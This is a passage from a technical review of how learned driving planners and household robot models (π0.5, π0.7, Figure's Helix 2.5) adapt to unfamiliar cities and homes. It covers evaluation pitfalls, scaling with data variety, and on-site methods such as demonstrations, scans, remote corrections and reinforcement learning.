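Steps 4 and 5 are there because errors can build up from one frame to the next. Reducing uncertainty can also make a network more confident in a wrong answer. The whole procedure takes about 18 milliseconds per frame for SparseDrive.

Adaptation reduced the Boston-trained planner's path error in all three Singapore districts. The largest improvement was in One-North, where the error fell from 1.06 to 0.90 m and the collision rate from 0.45% to 0.25%. In Holland Village, the error fell only from 1.32 to 1.25 m and the collision rate from 0.51% to 0.47%. Adaptation closed between 10% and 36% of the gap in path error between these districts and Boston. Yasarla and colleagues improved SparseDrive considerably more by fine-tuning it on local driving, though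 the two groups trained and scored the planner differently.

The comparison in step 2 makes these gains hard to interpret. In the recordings, a local driver controls the car, so its current position gives the method an example of human driving after a short delay. In a driverless car, the planner's own decisions determine the position. If the planner wrongly chooses to drift right and the car follows the plan, the prediction matches the position and step 2 detects no error. The method may therefore work better in a car with a safety driver at the wheel than in one without.

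Fang and colleagues had five adapted planners drive in simulation, on ten routes with heavy noise added to the camera images. All five scored better overall with adaptation, and one of them had collisions on four routes instead of seven. The results are useful evidence about poor images, but the experiment didn't involve a change of city.

Li and colleagues found a more basic problem when they tried two methods they class as test-time adaptation. One was based on Tent, a well-known technique that makes a network's outputs more certain. Their version reduced the differences between several paths that the planner drew for the same scene. The mean offset fell to 3.4 m, about half the offset after retraining. But the planner also drew almost the same path for every scene, at about 79 km/h. The average distance between paths for different scenes was 10 m instead of 105 m.

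The other method used a small network to set normalization values from the car's geographic location. It also produced a low offset, but its paths covered only 12 m in eight seconds, which is walking pace, and a car moving that slowly can't stray far sideways. Li and colleagues withdrew this method and advise others to also report, with any such result, how much the paths drawn for one scene vary and how far apart the paths for different scenes are.

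The retrained planner's paths grew from 164 to 187 m, so slowing down doesn't explain its lower offset. But 187 m in eight seconds is 84 km/h, which is oddly fast for a campus, a suburb and a park. The reward included forward progress, and retraining may have made the planner favor it too heavily.

### When better predictions make worse driving

All the results so far are open-loop, except for the simulated driving by Wang and colleagues, Khanzada and Kwon, and Fang and colleagues. In closed-loop testing, the planner controls the car, so its mistakes affect the rest of the drive. The two kinds of test can give opposite results, as Li and colleagues found with nuPlan, a public dataset and simulator covering Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

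Researchers fine-tuned a planner on three of four cities and tested it in the fourth, repeating this with each city as the test city. When Singapore was the test city, fine-tuning reduced the open-loop offset there by 35%, from 8.6 to 5.6 m. But when the planner drove in a simulated Singapore where the other cars reacted to it, fine-tuning lowered its overall score from 0.858 to 0.598 on a scale of 0 to 1. Its score for staying on the drivable part of the road fell from 0.97 to 0.76. The fine-tuned planners also scored below the original in the other three cities, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four cities.

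Accumulating errors are one likely reason a planner can do well in an open-loop test but drive badly. Suppose a planner chooses a new path every half-second and steers 10 cm too far left each time. In an open-loop test, every scene starts from the human driver's position, so the error never exceeds 10 cm. When the planner drives, the car is a metre too far left after five seconds. Human drivers rarely get into that position, so recordings of human driving contain few examples of how to recover from it.

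Open-loop scores can also penalize sensible choices. If the recorded driver entered a roundabout and the planner would have waited for the next gap, the path error is several metres, even though both choices are safe. A planner can also score well by keeping its current speed and course, because drivers do that most of the time, but the few seconds when they do something else are the ones that matter for safety.

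The offset that Li and colleagues used may make the problem worse, because it seems to change little with the side of the road the planner chooses. In Singapore, planners whose training included the city had offsets of 5.1 to 5.6 m, and the one trained only on American cities had an offset of 5.6 m. If the offset were sensitive to driving side, local training should have made a clearer difference.

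Open-loop tests are still useful for discarding bad planners, because they cost little to run and use real images. But a company that has adapted its planner to a new city can't take a lower path error as evidence that the car will drive better. It needs closed-loop tests in simulation, then supervised driving on the city's streets.

### Training on more cities

A planner that learned from many cities should depend less on the habits of any one city. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds in road works, where cones and barriers override the usual lanes. They used ordinary dashcam videos to reconstruct 4,244 drives in 17 American cities, including the car's position and the objects around it. They then fine-tuned a planner that turns a camera image into a four-second path.

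| Training data | Average path error in all 17 cities |
|---|---|
| No road-works videos | 1.390 m |
| Los Angeles | 0.943 m |
| 10 cities | 0.824 m |
| 17 cities | 0.827 m |
| 17 cities, with about twice as many scenes | 0.808 m |

Training on Los Angeles alone provided about 80% of the improvement that training on all 17 cities did, and it helped in 15 of the other 16. The planner mainly lacked training examples of road works, which any of these cities could provide. Adding cities helped until there were ten. Scenes from the remaining seven hardly mattered, so those cities can't have differed much from the first ten. The extra cities mainly improved the later part of each path. Planners trained on one city and on 17 were almost equally accurate for the first 1.5 seconds, but anticipating a lane closure requires looking further ahead.

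All 17 cities are in one country, where traffic keeps right and road works follow similar national standards. The levelling-off after ten cities is therefore weak evidence about a move abroad. Wang and colleagues note that large models from Wayve have worked without local training in cities similar to those they were trained on, but that driving in cities with very different traffic still requires local recordings.

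Ghosh and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, with less encouraging results. The planners received the positions of objects directly, so they didn't have to recognize them. Three learned planners, trained on a million ordinary driving scenes, scored between 18 and 33 out of 100, and one of them had collisions in 52% of the scenes. A planner that follows hand-written rules scored 53, and a combination of a learned planner with rule-based safety checks scored 58. The strict scoring penalized a car for leaving the lanes the human driver had used, even if another route was safe. With that penalty relaxed, the combination scored 69 and the best purely learned planner scored 43.

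The researchers then trained the weakest of the learned planners on road works. Data from one city improved its driving across all 17 cities, and data from more cities improved it further. With data from all 17, its score came close to the 24 points that the second-best learned planner got without such training, but the hand-written rules scored more than twice that.

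## Household tasks in a home the robot has never seen

Rule-based checks can stop a driverless car from carrying out some bad plans. In the π0.5 study, Physical Intelligence's robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms without such checks. Simple motor controllers followed the network's outputs, with no separate path planning or collision detection. If the network misjudges the position of a shelf in a new kitchen, no other software stops the arm from hitting it.

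Home robots can do useful work in homes that are new to them. In September 2026, the robot maker Figure tested a humanoid robot in 30 homes it had never entered, and the robot completed 56% of its chores.

### From camera images to arm movements

A vision-language-action model usually begins as a network trained on images and text from the web. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering. The network receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, together called o, and a written instruction ℓ. π0.5 decides what to do in two steps:

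P(s, a | o, ℓ) = P(s | o, ℓ) × P(a | o, s)

Here s is the smaller task the network writes first, and a is the one second of movement that follows. The last factor doesn't contain the original instruction ℓ, so the instruction affects the movements only through s. If the network writes "pick up the cup" when the robot should fetch a plate, the arm may move correctly but pick up the wrong object.

Each of the movement's 50 steps consists of 18 or 19 numbers. Each arm needs seven, for six joints and a gripper. The wheeled base needs three, and the lift that raises the arms needs one or two. The network produces all of them by flow matching. In training, it receives a recorded movement a blended with random noise ω:

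a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement), and the network learns to predict the difference between ω and a. In use, it turns noise into a movement in ten steps. This lets it produce any one of several good movements. If half the recordings show a mug gripped by the handle and half by the rim, a network that predicted the average would close the gripper between the two.

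### How a policy becomes tied to one room

Like most driving planners, these models learn by imitation, so they can also learn behaviour that works only where people made the recordings. If every recording shows a mug on the same spot of the same worktop, a model can reproduce the recordings either by finding the mug in the image or by always reaching 40 cm forward. The fixed reach fails as soon as somebody moves the mug. A model can also come to depend on the edge of a particular table or the shadow of a particular cupboard.

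A change in camera angle causes a similar problem. The policy learns to convert a position in the image into an arm movement, using recordings made with the camera in certain places. If the camera then turns by 5° and the policy interprets the image as before, the gripper closes about 9 cm to one side of an object a metre away. In a car, engineers can correct such an error by measuring the camera's new angle and updating a rotation matrix. This kind of policy has no such matrix, because the conversion is spread across its weights. Putting the camera back where it was is usually easier than retraining the policy.

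Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured in *LIBERO-Plus* how strongly policies depend on such details. They took ten models that did well on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and changed one feature of the scene at a time. Some of the models were variants of one another. The table gives the share of tasks completed, both on average across the ten models and for π0, the predecessor of π0.5.

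| Change | What varied | Ten models | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | Distance, position and angle of the outside camera | 28.5% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose | Joint angles of the arm | 30.5% | 6.6% |
| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 50.8% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 60.9% | 70.4% |
| Light | Brightness, colour, direction and shadows | 61.0% | 79.6% |
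| Instruction | Longer or less direct wording | 65.3% | 61.0% |
| Background | Textures of walls and surfaces | 67.5% | 78.5% |

The camera result applies less directly to a mobile robot than to an arm clamped to a table with its camera on a separate stand, which the owner has to set up again after moving. Fei and colleagues tilted the camera by only 2° to 10°, but they also moved it to as much as twice its original distance and swung it round the scene within cones of 15° to 75°. A mobile robot carries its cameras with it, so a new home wouldn't change their position on its body nearly that much. The effect of the starting pose is harder to dismiss for a mobile robot, which will rarely begin a chore in exactly the posture it had in a recording.

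A camera on the robot's wrist helps. It moves with the gripper and shows the object close up, wherever the table is. One model with a wrist camera completed 59.7% of the tasks after the outside camera moved, while a version without one completed 16.8%. When the researchers blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks.

In tests with altered layouts, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to five of the ten models. Moving the target reduced success much more, which suggests that the models had partly memorized where to reach.

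### When the instruction makes no difference

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm, but this may be because the models often weren't using it. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, blank instructions, its success rate hardly changed on the group of tasks that involve picking up different objects. It fell significantly only on long tasks with several stages.

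They then named a different object in the same scene, changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", for example. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot often carried on with the original task. In training, each scene had always been paired with the same task, so the scene alone was enough to determine the right movement. An owner who asks for the tomato sauce would get the soup, and a benchmark that always asks for the soup wouldn't reveal the fault.

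A move to a new home also changes many things at once. Suppose new lighting reduces a robot's success rate to 80% of its former level, and a different camera position reduces it to 70%. If the effects were independent, both changes together would leave 56%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and consistently found lower success rates than this kind of calculation predicts. Tests that vary one feature at a time therefore tend to overestimate how well a robot will work somewhere entirely new.

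More varied training helps with some of this. The researchers fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful recordings they had made with altered scenes. Its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a changed starting pose, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. These gains are a best case, because the training scenes contained the same kinds of change as the test. A company preparing a robot for real homes can't list all the differences in advance, so it has to record in many homes and hope they cover enough.

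### Training in a hundred homes

Physical Intelligence took this approach with π0.5. The company cites earlier work, including *Robot Utility Models* (2024) and a data-scaling study by Lin and colleagues (2024), as evidence that simple skills such as opening drawers can carry over to new places if the recordings come from enough different places. Cleaning a kitchen is harder because it combines many skills, and nobody can record every combination in every kind of kitchen.

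The company recorded about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes. That is the most relevant data, but it made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other sources:

- Stationary robot arms in a wider range of homes. They are lighter than the mobile robots and easier to transport.
- Various robots in laboratories, doing anything from folding shirts to grinding coffee.
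- Images from the web, with captions, questions and answers, or the locations of objects.
- Robot recordings in which people had labelled each smaller task, such as "adjust the blanket".

A second phase focused on household work. It dropped the laboratory recordings and added examples of people guiding a robot through a chore by telling it each step.

To find out how much the number of homes mattered, Physical Intelligence trained versions with mobile-robot recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. It used the same number of distinct examples for each version, so any benefit had to come from variety rather than more data. The company then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed.

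Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. On these four chores, the model trained in 104 other locations did about as well as one that had also trained on recordings from the test rooms.

Two other models trained only on mobile-robot recordings, one on those from the 104 locations and the other on those from the test rooms. Both did significantly worse than the full model, so local recordings couldn't replace broad training, even in the rooms they came from. A company that trains on data from a customer's home will therefore probably benefit most from it if the model already has broad training.

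Only the rooms and the particular objects were new to the robot. The training data included all four chores, so the result is narrower than "new home" suggests. The test rooms may also have resembled the training homes more than a randomly chosen home would, because the company selected both.

### Why other robots and web images matter

Physical Intelligence also removed one source at a time. In each test of how well the robot followed instructions, it had five objects in front of it and an instruction to move one of them. The researchers put the right object farther away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would choose it only about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence gives these results:

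| Training data | Familiar kinds: right object chosen | Familiar kinds: task completed | Unfamiliar kinds: right object chosen | Unfamiliar kinds: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No stationary arms in homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference for familiar kinds of objects, such as tongs and cups. It helped with kinds absent from the robot recordings, such as a funnel or safety goggles, probably because web images show what the words refer to. Data from the stationary arms mattered most. Without it, the robot chose the right unfamiliar object in only a third of the trials, not far above the 20% expected from a policy that ignores the instruction. This is useful for a company with a limited budget, because carrying a light arm into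 another home costs less than bringing a mobile robot.

The full model scored higher on unfamiliar objects than on familiar ones. However, the test with unfamiliar objects used only a drawer, while the test with familiar objects averaged results for a drawer and a sink, so the higher score doesn't mean that novelty helped the model.

In the complete cleaning tasks, removing either source of other-robot data significantly reduced performance. Removing web data had no statistically significant effect there.

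The choice of smaller tasks also affected the results. Examples of people guiding the robot step by step made up only about 11% of the data for this part, but leaving them out made the robot significantly worse. Of all the methods tested, the robot did worst when the language model GPT-4 chose the steps without any training on robot data. It did better with the full model than when a human expert chose the steps. Evidently the steps have to suit what this particular robot can do, so general knowledge of how to clean a kitchen isn't enough.

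### What still went wrong

π0.5 also worked in three real homes, where it put away dishes, laundry and small items in tasks lasting about two to five minutes. Some problems kept coming back. Unfamiliar drawer handles caused trouble, and some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open. When it wiped up a spill, its own arm could hide the spill from the camera. Sometimes it opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

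These failures call for different remedies. More homes in the training data should help with unfamiliar handles, because the model can learn from examples how to hold them. More data won't help if a cabinet door needs more force than the arm can apply. The hidden spill is partly a memory problem, since the robot saw the spill before its arm covered it. π0.5 used little information from earlier moments, and Physical Intelligence suggests that more memory would also help a robot move between rooms and remember where the owner keeps things.

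### What mock homes and ten trials can show

A mock kitchen is good for comparing models because researchers can put the same dishes in the same places for each one. Physical Intelligence also alternated between models so that changes in the room wouldn't favour one of them. The company found that results in its mock rooms were representative of those in the three real homes. But a mock kitchen contains only the difficulties its builders put there, so it can't show how often real homes have cluttered worktops, stiff drawers or a dog in the way.

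The scores also included partial credit. In the dishes task, the robot earned one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink, so it would have scored 50% if it picked up all four but placed none in the sink. In the drawer task, it earned a point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. A score of 75% could mean that three-quarters of the attempts succeeded completely, or that the robot completed every step except closing the drawer on every attempt.

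Physical Intelligence usually ran only ten trials per task for each model. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 independent trials, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. Pooling four tasks gives 40 trials, and 32 successes would narrow the interval to between 65% and 90%. Forty trials can distinguish a good model from a bad one, but they can't reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 70% one. The company's partial-credit scores behave a little differently but have a similar limitation.

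More trials in the same rooms wouldn't show how much homes differ. Suppose one home in five has drawer handles that the gripper can't hold. A test in three homes would miss such handles about half the time, because the chance that all three homes lack them is 0.8³, or 51%. With 30 homes, the chance of missing them falls to about one in 800.

The company also removed trials it had cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes. This makes sense when comparing models, but an owner would count a breakdown in the middle of a chore as a failure.

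### π0.7 in unfamiliar kitchens

Physical Intelligence's model of April 2026 dealt with some of the weaknesses that Fei and colleagues had found. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a larger change in what the model receives than in how it moves the arm. Besides the instruction, the prompt can contain a target speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes. During training, these describe what happened in each recording, so the model can learn from slow or failed attempts without treating them as good examples. In use, the prompt always specifies top quality and no mistakes.

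The prompt can also include a subgoal image, which shows how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image-generating model produces it from the current camera images and the next small task. For "open the fridge door", the image can show where the gripper should hold the handle, a detail missing from the text. The software makes a new image whenever the task changes, or after four seconds.

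Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They used 14 scenarios, each with a sequence of three to six instructions, such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed a significantly larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor, π0.6. The score counts individual instructions, so it can be high even if the robot often fails to complete the whole sequence. If a robot follows each instruction 80% of the time, it completes a sequence of five about a third of the time, assuming the steps are independent.

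Another experiment tested whether the model would follow instructions that contradicted its training. In the training recordings, robots always put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers told the robot to do the opposite. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings showed only the move from fridge to microwave. Earlier models had difficulty with both tasks. π0.7 did much better, though it needed the subgoal images to succeed at the microwave task. The earlier models' failure is the same kind as fetching the soup when someone asks for tomato sauce, and π0.7's results show that broad data and richer prompts can reduce it considerably.

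Variety in the data again mattered more than quantity. The researchers trained one version of the model without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Although both versions had the same amount of data, the first did much worse on short tasks it had never practised.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. Ai and colleagues put its success at 60% to 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a robot that has never performed them. They also acknowledge that "new" is hard to define with so much training data. A robot may never have practised loading an air fryer, but a similar movement could appear in a recording of some other chore. For the owner this hardly matters if the robot can load the air fryer. It does matter for predicting what will happen with the next appliance, which may have nothing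 similar in the data.

### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

Figure's test comes closer to a robot's first day in a customer's home. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on September 17 that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was having its humanoid robot, Figure 03, do tasks there without new training. The robot used a model named Helix 2.5 and had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels.

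腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese report on the test, describes strict rules. The robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in the living room, and putting away only most of them earned no credit. A trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. Figure didn't adjust the model for any of the homes. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the training data for these tasks.

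According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), another Chinese report, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), with an average of 14 trials per home. If the trials were independent, the uncertainty would be about 5 percentage points either way. It is probably somewhat larger, because trials in the same home share rooms and furniture.

All-or-nothing scoring makes Figure's average look low next to scores that give partial credit. A robot that put away each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear a floor of 14 toys in only 56% of its attempts. This example shows how small errors add up over a long task, but it doesn't estimate how well Figure's robot handles toys, because the company's average covers three different chores. An owner may mind toys left on the floor less than the score implies, but a robot that needed rescuing in nearly half of its chores would be a nuisance.

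The robot had learned all three chores before the test, from recordings made elsewhere. The homes and objects were new, as in most of the π0.5 tests. Before training on the chores, Helix 2.5 had trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. A model with the same design and the same chore recordings, but without Index, succeeded only 9% of the time. No single test chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the gain can't have come mainly from a large number of recordings of people doing the test chores.

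Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed recordings from a place before it could work there. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate Helix 02 had reached at one such site, with half as much training data for the chores and no recordings from the 30 test homes. This agrees with the π0.5 result that broad experience can replace local recordings. However, Figure ran the test itself, in homes it had chosen and with three chores it had prepared for. The test doesn't show what the robot would do if its owner asked for a different chore on the first day.

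### Robots on sale in late 2026

A home robot can avoid many of these difficulties if a person steers it remotely. NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year, but that it would not be fully autonomous at first and operators would control it. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) reported that the robot was already on sale, but that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled it.

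Robots with better hardware still need this help. In July, 1X presented new hands for NEO that can sense touch and control how hard they grip. Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Good hands make it less likely to crush a glass, but the software still has to find the glass and identify where it belongs.

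A remote operator can cope with an unfamiliar handle or guess which cupboard holds the plates, so a successful first day may be weak evidence of what NEO's own software can do. Remote help also requires someone to be available when the robot gets stuck, and Mielnik notes that it raises privacy concerns because a stranger can see inside the home.

Two robots can both finish 90% of their chores and still differ greatly, if one works alone and the other needs an operator for half of them. A buyer should ask what share of chores the robot completes without human control in homes that weren't in its training data, and how many minutes of remote help it needs per hour of work. Figure counts a trial as a failure if it involves a single safety intervention. That rule is a good basis for such a measure, provided the company also counts operator takeovers for any other reason.

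## Teaching a robot its new home

Figure's humanoid failed in 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. After a robot arrives, people can reduce such failures by giving it information about the home or training it further. The table lists the main methods from least to most demanding.

| Method | What changes | Who has to help | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour or notes | Stored text and pictures | Owner | Minutes |
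| Demonstrations | Weights, for one task | Owner | About 20 minutes per simple task |
| Phone scan and simulation | Weights, so far for navigation | Owner and company | Two hours or so, plus training |
| Remote corrections | Weights, at the next update | Company's operators | Seconds each, over months |
| Practice | Weights, or a small added network | Supervisor beside the robot | Hours to days per task |

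### Notes and tours

A robot that handles plates well may still put them in the wrong cupboard after a move. It only needs to be told where plates go in the new home, which doesn't require retraining. In TidyBot, a research project from 2023, a person gave a few examples, such as a yellow shirt going in the drawer and a black one in the closet. A language model summarized the examples as a rule, that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and applied it to clothes the person hadn't mentioned. The method chose the right place for 91% of new objects in a written test, and a real robot put away 85% of its objects.

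A tour can supply locations as well. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers recorded a video tour of an 836 m² office and linked the frames into a simple map. Someone could then hold up a plastic bin and ask where to return it. A multimodal model picked the matching frame, and the robot drove there. It reached the right place about nine times in ten, but the test took place in an office and covered only navigation.

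An owner who rearranges the kitchen can correct the robot's notes by changing one line. But the notes have to last. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced long- and short-term memory for its models, which lets them carry out tasks longer than ten minutes, but a home robot also has to remember for months that the colander is kept under the sink. Notes also don't help a robot that finds the right drawer but can't open it.

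### A few demonstrations from the owner

Dobb-E, a system that New York University researchers and their partners presented in 2023, let people teach a robot such movements at home. The owner used a cheap grabbing stick with an iPhone attached, so that the gripper and camera matched the robot's. In five minutes, the owner could record about two dozen demonstrations of opening a particular drawer. The researchers then spent about 15 minutes fine-tuning a network that had already been trained on 13 hours of recordings from 22 homes. The robot succeeded 81% of the time across 109 tasks in ten New York homes. Strong shadows and uneven demonstrations by non-experts caused problems.

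Twenty chores at 20 minutes each would take almost seven hours, and owners would have to repeat some of that work after the next move. Later research has tried to spare them the effort. Robot Utility Models, a 2024 project involving some of the same researchers, collected about a thousand demonstrations per task in many places. Its robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places without local demonstrations, if they could check their work and try again. This fits the finding from π0.5 that varied training can replace local data.

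Demonstrations still help with unusual tasks, but companies rather than owners now tend to supply them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service through which robot makers upload recordings, fine-tune the company's latest models and run them over the internet. The makers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One maker, Almond, took four days to teach its robot to smooth the edges of small metal spacers. Four days is fast for a factory job but long for teaching a home robot to use one kitchen cupboard. Some early users also had network problems, so a home robot that relies on such a service could work in the living room but fail in a garage with poor Wi-Fi.

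### Training in a scan of the home

A robot can also practise in a digital copy of its surroundings. *EmbodiedSplat* (2025) tested this for navigation. The robot receives a photograph taken somewhere in a room and has to stop within a metre of that spot. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the room with an iPhone, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
2. Build a 3D model from the recording in one to two hours. The software uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded views.
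3. Generate 1,000 practice trips in the model.
4. Take a policy that has already trained in many other buildings and train it for another 20 million steps in the copy.
5. Run the new policy in the real room.

The researchers compared two starting policies, one trained in scans of real buildings and the other in artificial homes. They also compared their own 3D models with models from the phone app Polycam. They tested each version on ten trips in a real lounge.

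| Earlier training | No local training | Trained in the splat model | Trained in the Polycam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of real buildings | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Artificial homes | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The rise from five to seven successful trips could easily be luck. The evidence is stronger when the versions are combined, because 23 of 40 trips succeeded with local training and 6 of 20 succeeded without it. But all 60 trips took place in one room.

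Here too, training in a copy of the room couldn't replace training in a wide range of buildings. Two policies trained only in the copy were almost perfect in simulation, but in the real lounge one succeeded on five trips out of ten and the other on one. *EmbodiedSplat* attributes such failures to changes in lighting, sensor noise and imprecise movement.

Many owners may not need a scan for navigation. The researchers cite earlier work in which a similar policy reached 90% in the real world without local training. They think it did worse in their lounge because it had trained mostly in apartments. A scan should therefore be most useful in a home with an unusual layout. The company would have to do the computing, since the researchers trained each policy on 16 data-centre graphics processors.

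A scan also records the home as it was on one day, and the furniture may move later. *Phone2Proc* (2023), an earlier method, allowed for this by turning each phone scan into many simulated rooms with different objects, materials, lighting and clutter. Its robot had to find a particular kind of object, and its success rate rose from 34.7% to 70.7% in a study of 234 trials in five places, two of them apartments. This is stronger evidence for homes than ten trips in a lounge, though it too covers only navigation. Opening a drawer also depends on how hard the robot has to pull, which a scan doesn't show.

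### Corrections from remote operators

Weave Robotics, a San Francisco company, has people on call for when its laundry-folding robots get stuck. Its first home model, Isaac 0, stays at a table. The successor costs $7,999, and Popa (2026) describes it in *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* as wheeled and fingerless.

Reports differ on how much human operators do. According to 爱范儿's *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026), a specialist may make a correction lasting 5 to 10 seconds and then return control to the robot. IT之家's *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026) reports that Isaac 1 folds shirts and shorts by itself but needs a person to steer its arms for more complicated items such as trousers. One operator could look after many homes if they only made brief corrections, but it would be much more expensive to have a person steer the arms for most of a family's laundry.

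An operator's correction gets the shirt folded, and a recording of it can also improve the model. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) explains why. Like a driving planner, a robot that learned by imitation can get into situations that its training recordings rarely include, for example by gripping a sleeve too low. The correction shows how to recover. Ultra, which makes warehouse packing robots, trains its next models on such interventions.

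Weave's own figures suggest that data from a company's robots can help a lot. Physical Intelligence (2026) published a comparison of two versions of its model π0.6, both fine-tuned for Weave. For one version, Weave's data was also included in pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns general skills. That version had 42% fewer missed grasps per load of laundry, counting only runs of two or more misses, and needed 50% fewer human interventions.

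The figures come from the two companies, which didn't report the number of loads. The figures also cover all of Weave's data, so they can't show how much the corrections contributed. The accompanying videos show a laundromat, where the robot folds all day at the same table. A home robot would handle a smaller variety of clothes, but probably in worse light and with more clutter around it. Its owner would also have to wait for any improvement until the company trained and released a new model.

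### Practice with rewards

Corrections have limits even with a skilled operator. Taking over interrupts the robot, and a person can't easily teach it to shave a second off every fold. Reinforcement learning uses the robot's own attempts instead. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, combined it with corrections in a method called Recap:

1. Let the robot attempt the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes takes over.
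2. Train a second network, the value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts receive a large penalty.
3. Work out whether each movement brought the robot closer to success than expected.
4. Train the policy on all the attempts, good and bad, with each movement labelled positive or negative. Afterwards, always ask it for positive movements.

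The third step calculates the advantage of a movement that lasts N steps:

A = V(after) − V(before) − N

The value function's output, V, is minus the predicted number of remaining steps. A movement's advantage, A, is the change in V minus the number of steps taken. If V rises from −100 to −30 over 50 steps, A is 70 − 50 = 20, so the movement saved 20 steps compared with the prediction. If V rises only to −80, A is 20 − 50 = −30. A clumsy grasp can therefore get a low A even if the failure it causes happens much later. The method labels a movement positive if A exceeds a threshold for the task, and it always labels an operator's corrections positive.

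On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The simpler task of folding T-shirts and shorts used no corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts, shared among four robots, raised productivity by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Productivity on that task fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

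Practice can also correct a specific fault. The robot sometimes folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts from a starting position that often led to this mistake, it succeeded 97% of the time.

These numbers are large for a household. A family that washes ten T-shirts and pairs of shorts a week would need 30 weeks to provide 300 attempts, unless someone unfolded the clothes so the robot could practise on them again. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on people to judge attempts, intervene and reset the scene. It makes more sense for the company to do this training in its own rooms. There is some evidence that the skill then carries over to other homes. The trained robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it, working for more than two hours without interruption.

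A faster method from March 2026 practises only the hardest few seconds of a task. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, froze the main model and trained a small network to adjust the movements it proposes. The small network receives a compressed summary of the main model's internal signals, called the RL token, and learns to maximize

Q(x, a) − β‖a − ã‖²

Here x is the current situation, ã is the movement the main model proposed, and a is the adjusted movement. Q estimates how likely a is to lead to quick success. The second term penalizes large departures from ã, so the robot tries variations on a reasonable movement instead of moving at random.

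Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that training raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 65% on a task that involved driving a tiny screw. On the easier task of plugging in an Ethernet cable, the main gain was speed, and half of the robot's final attempts were faster than every human demonstration. Training on the cable task took two hours, but the robot collected data for only 15 minutes of that time. Resets and other overhead took up the rest.

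The 15 minutes don't include preparation. Xu and colleagues first collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task and fine-tuned the main model on them. Practice then took 400 to 1,000 attempts, during which a person judged the results and decided when the small network should take over. The researchers tested precise assembly and plugging tasks, not household chores. In a home, the method might help a robot open a stiff cupboard latch that it can already reach. Four hundred failed attempts at a latch would do little harm, but practicing with wine glasses would be expensive because failed attempts could break them.

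### What a reset should erase

Each of these methods leaves data on the robot or on a company's servers. Which data to remove depends on whether the robot is only moving or also changing owner.

| Stored item | Same owner, new home | New owner |
|---|---|---|
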